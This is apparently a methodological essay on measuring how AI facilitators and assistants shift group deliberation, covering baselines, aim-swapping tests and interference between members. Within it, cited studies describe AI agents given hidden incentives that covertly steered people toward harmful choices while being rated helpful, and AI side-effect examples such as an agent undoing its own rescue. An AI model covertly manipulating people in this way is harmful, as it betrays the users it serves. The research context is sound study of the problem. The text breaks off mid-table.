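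A simple model in the paper helps interpret that figure. Suppose that a leader who dislikes the answer a meeting is heading towards changes it with probability β. If leaders and meetings are both evenly divided between two options, meetings whose leader favours an option will choose it with probability (1 + β)/2, and other meetings with probability (1 − β)/2. The leader's preference then explains a share β² of the variation. A share of one third would imply β ≈ 0.58, so leaders would overturn more than half of the answers they disliked.

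This probably overstates the leaders' influence in the São Tomé data. The averages for a few dozen leaders would vary somewhat by chance even if none of them had any influence. Chance is unlikely to explain all the variation, since the leader effects were significant at the 5 percent level on seven of 12 questions after the researchers allowed for differences between locations. But leaders also reported their meetings' answers, so some may have changed the report without changing the discussion. And because every meeting had a leader, the study could not measure the effect of having a leader compared with having none.

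*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) tested whether moderators who argue for an option change how a group votes. In the study, 107 students discussed their course requirements in groups of about five and then held a binding vote. Some moderators stayed neutral, while others argued for an option the researchers had assigned them. With neutral moderators, 17 percent of students voted for a long final paper over a series of short ones. When the moderator argued for the long paper, this rose by 20.5 points. Moderators who argued for an unpopular cumulative exam reduced support for the alternative by 19.8 points. These estimates are rough because there were only about 20 groups, but an AI's effect relative to a human facilitator could change a great deal if the human voiced a preference.

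Other experiments have found less variation. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues had a nationally representative sample of Tanzanian voters discuss how to use the country's natural gas revenue, and found no evidence that individual facilitators affected the results. In Finland, researchers randomly assigned people to deliberate in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on an automated online platform developed at Stanford that manages the speaking queue and agenda and prompts quiet participants. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026, *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*).

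The Finnish result is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace moderators of this kind, but the automated condition changed both the moderator and the software, and the effects of the two changes could have cancelled out. These human moderators also learn to keep their opinions to themselves and intervene little, which may be why replacing them makes little difference. How much a moderator intervenes can affect people's reactions. In a Singapore experiment, *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation Experience* (2019), participants considered a policy more legitimate after lightly moderated discussions than after heavily moderated ones.

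A claim that an AI "outperformed humans" is incomplete without a description of the humans. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that the Habermas Machine did better than human mediators at helping people find common ground. To apply that result to a city assembly, an organizer would need to know whether those mediators had as much skill, time and motivation as the person the city would hire.

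The number of human facilitators also matters. In the city experiment, 70 people facilitated the groups in the human condition, while a single model with one set of instructions facilitated all 70 AI groups. The experiment therefore compares an average across good and bad human facilitators with the average for only that model and prompt. If each human runs several groups, the analysis must also account for possible similarities among groups with the same facilitator.

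### Comparing an AI with another AI

Running a second AI with different instructions costs little more than running the first, and it keeps the chat, the software and the presence of an AI the same. This is the right baseline for someone choosing between prompts, but it can't detect influence that both versions share. In the charity experiment, the two AI facilitators lowered the share going to the Global Fund for Women by 3.8 and 5.5 points relative to no facilitator. A study that compared them only with each other would have estimated a difference of 1.7 points and missed most of the shift.

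*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI facilitators in three tasks: discussing a policy, dividing money and agreeing on a charity. In the first study, 144 groups of three had what the paper calls an expert facilitator, which was Google's Gemini 3 Flash with instructions the researchers wrote by hand for each task. The same model then used transcripts and participants' feedback to develop one set of 53 rules for all three tasks. In the second study, Gemini facilitated 154 new groups with those rules.

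An AI judge compared the two versions at 736 points in earlier conversations and rated the version with the learned rules better 61.4 percent of the time, counting ties as half. In the live groups, participants reported less friction with the learned version (1.42 compared with 1.60 on a five-point scale), and the AI took about a quarter fewer turns. However, the share of groups that reached a valid division of the money fell from 84.6 to 76.8 percent, with a confidence interval for the difference of about −17 to +1 points, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the learned version preserved all task outcomes is too strong.

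None of these results compares an AI with an expert human. To make that comparison, researchers would need to recruit several experienced facilitators by stated criteria and randomly assign each new group to one of them or to the AI. The facilitators and the AI would need the same information and time to prepare. Choosing the medium is harder, because text chat favours an AI that can read every message almost instantly and removes the faces and voices that a human facilitator has learned to read. Researchers could put both in the same chat to isolate differences in skill there, or let the human work with the group in person, which is closer to the choice an organizer faces. Participants will usually know whether their facilitator is human, so the estimate will also include their reaction to that knowledge.

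The GUIDE comparison has a further weakness, which is that the two versions ran in separate studies. Each study used the same tasks, survey questions and software, and the instructions were the only planned difference. But nobody randomly assigned groups to one study or the other. The observed difference is

(learned, study 2 − expert, study 1) = (learned, study 2 − expert, study 2) + (expert, study 2 − expert, study 1).

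The first term on the right is the effect of the new instructions. The second is how much the two sets of participants would have differed even with the same AI. The researchers could not observe how the second set would have done with the expert instructions, so they could not separate the two terms.

Before meeting any facilitator, participants in the second study were less favourable to AI facilitation, scoring 3.93 on a five-point scale compared with 4.10 in the first study. They later rated the AI's contribution to productivity 0.30 points lower than participants in the first study did. Liu and colleagues tried to correct for the initial difference in two ways. Subtracting each person's initial expectation from their later rating reduced the gap to 0.09 points, which was not significant. But subtraction assumes that someone who starts one point more favourable will give a rating one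 point higher. Using a regression, the researchers estimated that the rating would be only 0.44 points higher. With that correction, the gap was 0.21 points and remained significant.

Whether participants found the learned version less productive thus depends on the method of adjustment. Neither method can correct for unmeasured differences, such as what participants had heard about AI in the meantime. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate does not come from a randomized comparison. They could have run one by randomly assigning half of the 154 new groups to the expert instructions, but the sample for each version would have been smaller.

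### The average of several briefs

Sometimes there is no obvious default. Suppose an AI can present the assembly's proposal in four accurate briefs that differ in wording, and no official version exists. A researcher can randomly assign one brief to each of many assemblies and compare the average result for each brief with the average across all four. This measures how much an organizer changes the result by using a particular brief instead of drawing one at random.

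In this invented example, briefs A, B, C and D lead to passage rates of 48, 52, 55 and 61 percent. Their average is 54 percent, so brief D has an effect of +7 points. If an editor rejects brief A before the study begins, the average of the other three is 56 percent, and brief D's effect falls to +5 points.

| Brief | Passage rate | Effect relative to the average of all four | Effect relative to the average without A |
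|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | −6 | – |
| B | 52% | −2 | −4 |
| C | 55% | +1 | −1 |
| D | 61% | +7 | +5 |

Nothing about brief D or the people reading it has changed. Brief C even goes from apparently helping the proposal to apparently hurting it. In general, the effect of brief *j* is

Effectⱼ = pⱼ − (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K),

where p is a brief's passage rate, K is the number of briefs on the menu, and the weights w are the probabilities of drawing each one. Changing the menu or the weights changes the effect. If the researcher added a near copy of brief A to the original four, the average would fall to about 53 percent and brief D's effect would rise to about +8.

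It is also important to say whether the average includes the brief under study. Brief D is 7 points above the average of all four briefs but 9.3 points above the average of the other three. With K equally weighted briefs, the second figure is always K/(K − 1) times the first. Comparing two briefs directly avoids both problems, since D is 6 points above C regardless of which other briefs are included.

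For the average to be meaningful, the researcher should choose the briefs and their weights before collecting data, include the versions that organizers would plausibly use, and publish all the briefs. The study also needs many groups, because even with 100 assemblies per brief, the 95 percent interval for brief D's +7 would run from about −1 to +15.

The same issue can arise when researchers vary two uses of AI at once. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment with about 400 Finnish university students in spring 2026. The experiment varied the use of AI both for learning about the topic and for bringing different viewpoints together. If each use changes the effect of the other, the average effect of either one depends on how many participants also had the other.

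Comparing each brief with the average of all of them also can't reveal a bias they share, because with equal weights the effects always add up to zero. If the same AI wrote all four briefs, and each raised the passage rate by ten points compared with a brief by civil servants, the estimates would still be −6, −2, +1 and +7.

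## Why no baseline is neutral and what can still be measured

Comparing the four AI-written briefs with one written by civil servants would reveal a push that all four share, but civil servants also choose which facts to include and how to word them. To measure how far the AI moved an assembly from its uninfluenced position, a researcher would need an assembly that nothing had influenced, and there is a good argument that none exists. This argument rules out some claims about AI influence, but fewer than it might seem to.

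### The argument

Even an assembly with no AI and no facilitator is not a neutral baseline, because someone still has to open the meeting, the most talkative members still get the most attention, and some topic has to come first. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a large flying club's vote on the size and make-up of its fleet. The researchers, who belonged to the club, concluded that controlling the agenda alone can be enough to control a group's decision, although they could not yet tell how widely this holds.

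The order of proposals can affect a group's decision without anyone planning it. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had laboratory committees vote on a known series of proposals one after another. Members traded votes in ways that favoured the early proposals, even when no chair controlled the order. Chairs who did control the order arranged it to their own advantage, and the other members did little to punish them.

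A human facilitator adds another influence, sometimes a large one, as in São Tomé. Spada and Vreeland ran the moderator experiment, and one of them also sat in on the weekly meetings of the budget council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw moderators interrupt, shout, arrange the agenda strategically and even threaten participants. An AI might have a large effect compared with these moderators just because it left people alone.

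Members' opinions before the meeting are not a neutral baseline either, because they depend partly on how the pollster asks. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked people about 65 policy proposals, using questions from earlier polls. One proposal was to make voting "a civic obligation like jury duty", with small fines for people who don't vote. If the question mentioned only the fines, support would probably be lower, and any change after a discussion would be measured from that lower point. Averaging over several wordings doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the wordings.

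A newer difficulty is that AI can influence even a meeting without an AI facilitator, if members have already asked a chatbot about the proposal at home. Suppose an AI facilitator raises support by ten points among people who have never discussed the proposal with a chatbot, but by only two points among people who have, because they have already heard most of its arguments. If a fifth of the members have done so, the average effect measured in an experiment will be 8.4 points. If four fifths have, it will be 3.6. The measured effect falls by more than half, although AI may well have more influence over the public than before. Asking participants to avoid chatbots for a month would not remove the influence of what they had already learned from one, or from friends who use one.

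Some baselines may influence a group less than others. In Tanzania, Sandefur and colleagues found no sign that facilitators or fellow group members influenced participants, though someone outside the groups had still chosen the options they discussed.

### Measuring a change and judging it

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a neutral passage rate N did exist. The AI's brief would then push the result by P_AI − N, and the civil servants' brief would push it by P_CS − N. The difference between the two pushes is

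(P_AI − N) − (P_CS − N) = P_AI − P_CS.

N cancels, so a researcher doesn't need to know N, or even believe it exists, to measure how much the result changes when the AI's brief replaces the civil servants' brief. Similarly, a surveyor can measure how much higher one roof is than another without deciding where sea level is.

The argument therefore still allows claims about an AI's effect relative to a stated baseline. It rules out saying that the AI "moved the vote by ten points" without specifying the baseline. It also shows that some baselines, such as a public that has never used AI, may be impossible to set up in practice.

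A difference between two passage rates cannot show that either rate is the right one, so judging whether the AI steered the group wrongly requires a norm. Some norms concern the method of influence. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues in what their model wrote, which did not require deciding what participants would have believed otherwise. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and measures its effect by the shift in the user's beliefs. An honest argument could produce a shift of the same size, so under this definition the influence is manipulative because it is concealed.

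Other norms concern the result. The hiring task had a best candidate, so a facilitator that steered groups to another candidate led them to the wrong choice, regardless of what they would have chosen without it. Most political decisions have no established correct answer to compare the result against.

The argument does refute the popular norm that an AI distorts a decision whenever it moves a group away from what the group would have decided if left alone, because being left alone could mean several things. Someone could still reasonably object that the city's rules call for a brief by civil servants and that officials had no authority to replace it with an AI's. But this objection relies on the civil servants' brief having been agreed on, which would be true even if the brief were slanted.

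Researchers have proposed several reference points that might serve as a neutral baseline or as a norm.

### "Natural" shifts in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted companies to predict how a recommender would change its users' preferences before deploying it. They proposed flagging recommenders whose effects were far from "safe shifts", a set of changes they were willing to trust, rather than trying to define a bad change.

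One candidate for a safe shift was no change at all, which the researchers themselves called very crude. Another was the "natural" shift, which would ideally be how preferences evolve in a person who can see and absorb all the available content without a recommender narrowing it down. Since no such person exists, they used a recommender that picks items at random instead.

They measured distance from a safe shift by asking how much a user would have liked the same content with different preferences:

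D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ].

Here xₜ is the item the user chose at time *t*, uₜ represents the user's preferences under the recommender being tested, uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ represents the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift, and E is the average over possible histories. The product x · u is the value the user gets from the item. D is large when the chosen items appeal to the user given the preferences the recommender helped create, but would not have appealed to them given the preferences they would have had under the safe shift.

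In a simulation, researchers trained a recommender to maximize long-term engagement. Its content scored 7.49 when judged by users' current preferences, −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural preferences. When the training also rewarded the scores for initial and natural preferences, the three scores became 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement fell by about 30 percent, and the recommender changed users much less.

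The method can restrain a recommender, but the random feed in the simulation also moved people. With that feed, users' preferences drifted in the opposite direction from where the trained recommenders pushed them. A recommender that kept everyone where they started would therefore have departed from the "natural" path. A random feed also depends on the pool it draws from. If nine of ten available articles support a proposal, so will about nine of ten articles in the feed.

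Carroll and a different group of coauthors made a similar criticism in a 2023 paper on manipulation. They asked what to do if people would become more polarized without the recommender, and concluded that choosing a baseline involves a hidden value judgement. The 2022 paper had also acknowledged that its method would flag some harmless changes, and that simulated users may not behave like real ones.

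For an assembly, the equivalent would be a facilitator that randomly chooses which members to call on and which arguments to summarize. Researchers could easily run one, and it would be a useful baseline if they described it as random. Calling it natural would wrongly suggest that it shows how the members would have developed by themselves.

### Starting state and inaction

Researchers who work on AI side effects have met the same problem. They want to train an AI to complete a task without needlessly disrupting its surroundings, so they subtract a penalty from its reward:

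reward for the task − β × distance from a baseline state,

where β sets how heavily disruption counts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that common choices of baseline can each encourage bad behaviour.

If the baseline is the starting state, an AI penalized for any departure from it has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one simple simulated world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the AI takes the dish off the belt. Similarly, an AI facilitator penalized for any departure from the first morning's poll would have a reason to stop members from persuading one another.

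The inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the AI had done nothing from the beginning. Under this baseline, the AI has no reason to stop the customer from eating lunch, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. But if the AI's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the belt, an intact vase counts as a disruption, because the vase would have broken without the AI. The AI therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt to undo the disruption. Similarly, a facilitator that followed its instructions to correct a false cost estimate might then have a reason to talk members back into voting as they would have if they had believed the estimate.

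Krakovna and colleagues preferred a stepwise version, which compares the current state with the one that would exist if the AI had skipped only its latest action. This removes the AI's reason to undo its earlier work, but comparing the two states directly misses delayed effects. If the AI puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact when the states are compared, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes a broken vase. The fix is to simulate both situations forward with the AI inactive and compare the outcomes.

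Measuring an effect doesn't create these bad incentives, which arise in training, so the definitions are still useful for measurement. The starting-state baseline gives the before-and-after change, and the inaction baseline gives the effect relative to no AI. The stepwise baseline divides that effect among the AI's messages. Suppose 50 percent of assemblies pass the proposal if the AI stays silent, 58 percent if it sends one message and then stops, and 60 percent if it sends a second. The first message adds eight points and the second adds two, for a total effect of ten. The division depends on the order, though, since the second message might have added eight points if it had come first.

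Even inaction can mean more than one thing. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish an AI that is never turned on from one that is running but does nothing. Members who know that an AI is listening may speak more carefully even if it writes nothing, so a group could vote differently with a silent AI than with one that was never turned on.

### An AI described as neutral

Researchers can also compare an AI that has a hidden aim with one that doesn't. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to rate the options in hypothetical financial or emotional situations, such as choosing a product or handling a conflict. Each situation had one best option and three harmful ones. Participants then talked with one of three AI agents and rated the options again. A "neutral" agent had instructions to act for the user's benefit. Another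 had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same incentive and a list of psychological tactics. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed in each direction.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
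| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim made a large difference, and the list of tactics added little to the number of harmful choices. The size of the hidden aim's effect in the financial situations is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives different figures, 35.8 percent for the neutral agent and 62.3 percent for the agent with a hidden aim. The gap is 26.5 points by the abstract's figures and 33 by the others.

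"Neutral" is a misleading name for the control agent. Its instructions gave it an aim, and 60 percent of financial decisions changed in one direction or the other after people talked with it. The experiment had no condition without an AI, so we can't tell how many of those people would have changed their minds after a few minutes' thought. The neutral agent held people back if 45 percent would have moved to the best option unaided, but helped them if 15 percent would have.

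An unrelated conversation can have effects too. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a web research task, either directly or after a conversation. A neutral conversation changed how long the agents worked, how many websites they covered and how similar their searches were. The researchers kept it as a baseline because it let them separate the effects of persuasion from those of having any conversation. It was a good control, despite having effects of its own, because it matched the persuasive conversation in length. People may respond quite differently from AI agents, but the same reasoning applies to both.

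### What participants say they want

Another option is to ask people how they would like to be influenced. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest that a company such as Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. It could also ask users, after a change, whether they approve of it. An assembly could similarly ask members before a meeting whether they want the AI to challenge their views, propose compromises or only keep the list of speakers, and ask them afterwards whether they endorse the way they changed their minds.

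This has an advantage over a baseline that a researcher picks, because its authority comes from the participants. A member who asked to hear the best case against the proposal, heard it and then switched has little reason to complain about the AI. Carroll and colleagues note that the approach still involves value judgements. Companies may have an interest in ignoring what users want, and some wishes may be unethical to grant. Members of a group may also disagree. If 60 members want the AI to propose compromises and 41 don't, the assembly needs a rule for deciding, because the AI can't satisfy both.

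Approval after the event is weaker evidence than permission beforehand, because the influence may have produced the approval. In the financial situations studied by Sabour and colleagues, 86.8 percent of participants described the agent with a hidden aim as helpful. That agent would have scored well on a satisfaction survey, although more than half of the decisions had moved to a harmful option. Only 13.2 percent of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, but more may have been suspicious, since the researchers did not ask about motives directly.

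### Deliberative polls as a standard

Hewitt and colleagues propose judging an AI's influence by how closely it resembles the influence of a deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. People who disagree about which way opinion should move may still accept this as a fair way to move it. Participants hear from people who disagree with them and learn relevant facts, and if they change their minds, they plausibly do so for reasons they endorse.

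To test the idea, the researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each at random to one of 12 topics and one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model for an average of ten minutes, and the rest talked with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals within their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The researchers then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in one of four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023.

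Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The association was significant for proposals on both American politics (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues found no significant association in the travel group and concluded that the association came from discussing the topic, not just from using a chatbot. This is plausible, but the travel group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the discussion group, so an association of the same strength would have been harder to detect. A direct test of the difference between the two associations would be better evidence.

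An association also doesn't measure the size of the changes. It would have been just as strong if the models had moved everyone three times as far or had added the same boost to every proposal, and either could change the result of a vote.

Polarization followed a different pattern. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls, but grew by 0.03 after the AI conversations, a change not distinguishable from zero. Opinions overall drew closer together in the polls and became slightly more spread out after the conversations. This increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so some of it may come from rating the same proposals twice. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may tell people what they want to hear more than a political opponent would.

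They also list four limits of their standard. Experts must choose what goes into a poll's briefing materials, and they can't do so from what the paper calls a "view from nowhere". The ideal behind deliberative polls comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. Finally, an AI might differ from a poll because it has informed people better, in which case it would be a mistake to mark it down.

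The age of the polls is a serious problem for this set of questions. According to its supplement, *DeliberationBench* favoured recent polls on subjects that had changed little, even over polls on more important subjects. More than half of the 65 proposals concern chatbots and come from a poll held in 2023, when most people had much less experience with them.

A deliberative poll is therefore a fairly attractive candidate for a norm, but it isn't a neutral baseline. It also can't show how much an AI changed a group's decision, because the participants talked with the models one at a time and made no decision together. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, because an AI could produce the same shifts by very different means.

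### Comparing AI versions and reporting a range

The effect of replacing one version of an AI with another doesn't depend on any third condition. If 60 percent of assemblies pass the proposal with version A and 57 percent with version B, the difference is three percentage points, whatever an assembly would do without an AI. But the comparison misses any influence that both versions share, as with the two charity facilitators, and the deliberative poll study suggests that shared influence may be common. The effects of its six models on opinion did not differ significantly on 11 of the 12 topics, and the one significant difference did not survive correction for multiple tests. All six models moved people's opinions relative to the travel conversation, but comparing them only with each other would have suggested that they had almost no effect.

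When several baselines are reasonable, a researcher can report the effect relative to each. Suppose 60 percent of assemblies pass the proposal with the AI, and the study also includes assemblies with no facilitator, assemblies with a human facilitator, and assemblies that receive a brief drawn at random from a published list. The last column of the table assumes 400 assemblies in each condition.

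| Baseline | Passage rate under the baseline | Effect of the AI | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 50% | +10 points | +3 to +17 |
| Randomly drawn brief | 54% | +6 points | −1 to +13 |
| Human facilitator | 56% | +4 points | −3 to +11 |

The researcher can report that the AI raised the passage rate by an estimated 4 to 10 points, depending on which of these three alternatives it replaced. This range is more informative than any single figure, and reporting it prevents the researcher from picking the most convenient one.

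The width of the range depends only on the baselines. The AI's passage rate appears in all three effects, so it cancels when the smallest effect is subtracted from the largest, leaving 56 − 50 = 6 points. A wide range means that the alternatives lead to different decisions. If assemblies with human facilitators had passed the proposal 63 percent of the time, the range would run from −3 to +10 points, and whether the AI made passage more or less likely would depend on the baseline.

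The range from +4 to +10 also leaves out sampling error, so it is not a confidence interval, and two of the three intervals in the table include zero. To conclude that the AI raises the passage rate relative to all three baselines, the researcher needs a significant result for each one. This requirement is strict enough that no further correction for multiple tests is necessary. The study would need about 2,400 assemblies per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the four-point effect, and its chance of detecting all three effects would be a little lower. The range covers only the baselines in the study, so the researcher should choose them in advance and explain why each is a realistic alternative.

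### Swapping the AI's aim

A researcher can also measure how much control an AI gives to the person who writes its instructions. In an aim-swapping test, the same model facilitates every group with the same facts and nearly the same prompt, but a random half of the groups get a version with instructions to favour yes and the other half get one with instructions to favour no. The result is

Spread = Pr[yes | aim is yes] − Pr[yes | aim is no].

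If 68 percent of assemblies pass the proposal under one aim and 49 percent under the other, the spread is 19 points. The test works even though neither version is neutral. An effect this large is also easier to detect than a four-point difference, and about 100 assemblies per aim would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Dahl used the same logic in comparing bills that a senator supported with bills that the same senator opposed, but the senators' positions were not randomly assigned.

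Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned positions to human moderators. Some moderators argued for the less popular options and others for the popular ones. Support for short papers rose by about 14 points when the moderator argued for them and fell by about 20 points when the moderator argued for a long paper, a spread of roughly 35 points. For the exam, the spread was about 26 points.

The midpoint between the two aims is not a reliable estimate of the neutral result. For short papers, the midpoint is about 80 percent, close to the 83 percent with neutral moderators, but for the exam it is 87 percent, compared with 94 percent with neutral moderators. When nearly everyone already prefers one option, a moderator who argues for it has few people left to persuade, so the two aims do not have equally large effects.

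The study by Sabour and colleagues makes more sense as a rough version of this test. One agent aimed to benefit the user and the other pursued a hidden incentive, and the rates of harmful financial choices differed by 26.5 or 33 points, depending on which of the paper's figures are right. On this reading, the control agent doesn't need to be neutral, because the result concerns how much an operator could change people's choices by changing the agent's aim.

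Secretly giving an AI an aim in a real assembly would be hard to justify. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical choices, screened out people at risk of distress and told everyone the truth afterwards. Spada and Vreeland's students cast a binding vote, but the researchers balanced the moderators' positions so that they would not change the overall result, and the positions did not change it. To test an AI facilitator, researchers could pay participants to decide on a small sum of money. Participants would consent to the possibility that the facilitator has an aim and receive a full explanation at the end.

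A small spread is harder to interpret than a large one. The group may have resisted the AI, or the AI may have ignored its instructions, so the researcher should read the transcripts to see whether it pursued its aim. A large spread shows that an operator could use the AI to shift a decision, but not how much the AI changed the decision in an assembly where nobody gave it an aim. The test also misses any influence that is the same under both aims. If an AI facilitator lowered one charity's share by five points whichever charity it was told to favour, the spread would be zero, and the researcher could detect the effect only by comparing the result with some other way of running the meeting.

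## Randomizing groups whose members influence one another

An aim-swapping test with 100 assemblies per aim and 101 members per assembly would involve 20,200 people, but it would not produce 20,200 independent observations, because members influence one another. If a respected member changes her mind after reading the AI's summary and nine others follow her, counting ten changes of mind means counting much the same event ten times. The usual solution is cluster randomization, which randomly assigns whole groups, not individuals, to conditions. The analysis must also account for the groups, and researchers often disagree about how.

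### Interference

Interference occurs when one participant's outcome depends on who else is in the group or on what others were assigned. The usual definition of an average effect rules this out because it gives each person just two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, whatever happens to everyone else. This no-interference assumption is part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption".

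When group members talk, one member's vote can depend on which of the others have an AI assistant. If three people are about to discuss a proposal, and each may or may not have a private assistant, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to hand out the assistants, and a member could vote differently under each. In a group of ten, there are 1,024 ways. Vazquez-Bare (2019) points out in *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* that a study with 200 such groups would have only 2,000 people from whom to estimate 1,024 averages, one for each way of handing out the assistants. With 200 groups of 12, there would be more averages than people.

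Two further assumptions make the problem manageable. The first, partial interference, is that members influence only others in their own group. The second is that only the number of other members with an assistant matters, not which members they are. Together they cut the 1,024 averages to 20, since a member either has an assistant or doesn't, and between zero and nine others have one. The second assumption is doubtful for a committee, where an assistant for the chair could matter much more than one for a member who never speaks. Choosing the recipients at random helps, because the estimates then average over chairs and quiet members. But according to *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020), researchers still need an extra assumption of this kind to calculate how uncertain the estimates are.

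Interference can be large. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by the political scientist David Nickerson in two-voter households in Denver and Minneapolis. Canvassers urged whoever opened the door either to vote or to recycle. The appeal to vote raised turnout by 9.8 percentage points among the people who heard it, and by about 6 points among housemates who never met the canvasser. A researcher who had used the housemates as a control group would have estimated the effect at about 4 points.

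### When only some members have an AI assistant

Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran proposed a standard set of effects for this situation in 2008. Let Y(1; *s*) be average support for the proposal among members who have an assistant, in groups where a share *s* of members have one. Let Y(0; *s*) be average support among the other members of those groups, and Y(*s*) the average among all members. Compared with groups in which nobody has an assistant, the effects are

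Direct = Y(1; *s*) − Y(0; *s*)

Indirect = Y(0; *s*) − Y(0; 0)

Total = Y(1; *s*) − Y(0; 0)

Overall = Y(*s*) − Y(0; 0).

The direct effect is the difference between members who have an assistant and members who don't, within the same kind of group. The indirect effect is the effect of other people's assistants on a member who has none. The total effect is the sum of these two, and the overall effect is the average change across all members. The table gives an invented example with groups of ten, where 50 percent of members support the proposal when nobody has an assistant.

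| Members with an assistant | Support among them | Support among the others | Direct | Indirect | Total | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 62% | 52% | +10 | +2 | +12 | +4 |
| 8 of 10 | 65% | 60% | +5 | +10 | +15 | +14 |

As assistants become more common, their arguments reach everyone through the discussion, and the gap between members with and without one shrinks from 10 points to 5. A researcher who measured only that gap would conclude that the AI's influence had halved, even though its effect on the average member had more than tripled.

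The gap can also mislead in the other direction. Aronow and colleagues describe a cash-transfer experiment in Kenya that gave money to half the households in some villages. Three years later, recipients consumed $47 a month more than their neighbours, but the villages as a whole consumed $6 less than villages that received nothing.

The overall effect is the one that matters for a group decision, because the group makes one decision, not separate decisions for members with and without assistants. This effect has no single value, because it is defined only for a particular way of assigning the treatment (*Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference*, 2016). A claim about the influence of AI assistants therefore has to state how many members had one.

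To estimate all four effects, a researcher can use a randomized saturation design. The researcher randomly assigns each group a share of members who will get an assistant, such as none, two or eight out of ten, and then randomly picks those members. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) treats ordinary randomization within groups as the special case where every group has the same share, and cluster randomization as the special case where the only shares are none and all. A voter-turnout experiment in Chicago used four shares, sending mailings to all, half, one or none of the households in each small neighbourhood.

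Flipping a coin to decide whether each member gets an assistant is a poor substitute. In groups of ten, only about one group in 1,024 would have no assistants, the condition that serves as the baseline. Vazquez-Bare finds that fixing the number of recipients in each group gives more reliable inferences when groups are moderately large.

Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2019), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, show that if interference is limited and the sample is large, the usual comparison, which ignores interference, still comes close to the average effect of changing one person's assignment while leaving everyone else's alone. In the example, that is the direct effect of 5 or 10 points. However, the usual confidence intervals may be wrong, and the estimate is not the effect of giving everyone an assistant.

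Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied partial access to a chatbot across more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a hospital in China. They randomly divided physicians into two sets and offered the chatbot to a random half of the patients booked with the first set. The chatbot tended to warn against medication and recommend tests. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription than other patients of the same physicians, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test. Patients without access had the same outcomes in both sets, so there was no sign that physicians carried the AI's influence from one patient to the next.

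This is weak reassurance for an assembly. Only 17 percent of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so fewer than one in ten of an exposed physician's patients had done so. The patients also had no reason to talk to one another, whereas assembly members meet to talk.

Low use also makes it harder to estimate the effect of using an assistant. Chen and colleagues estimate that using the chatbot, rather than just having access to it, lowered the chance of a prescription by 27 points, which is roughly 4.6 divided by 0.17. The division assumes that access changed nothing for patients who didn't use the chatbot. That assumption would fail in a comparison between assemblies with and without assistants, because members who ignored their assistant would still hear from members who used theirs.

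### When the whole group has the same AI

An AI facilitator works with everyone in the group at once, so researchers cannot vary the share of members it works with. Members still influence one another, and in *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments*, Fu, Samii and Wang (2026) work out how this affects the analysis. They classify experiments by whether the groups existed beforehand or the researcher formed them at random, and by whether members affect one another's outcomes.

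An ordinary robust standard error treats each person as an independent observation, while a clustered one allows the outcomes of people in the same group to be correlated. When all groups are the same size, clustering gives the same answer as averaging each group's members and treating the average as one observation.

| Groups | Members influence one another | What the difference in averages estimates | Valid standard errors |
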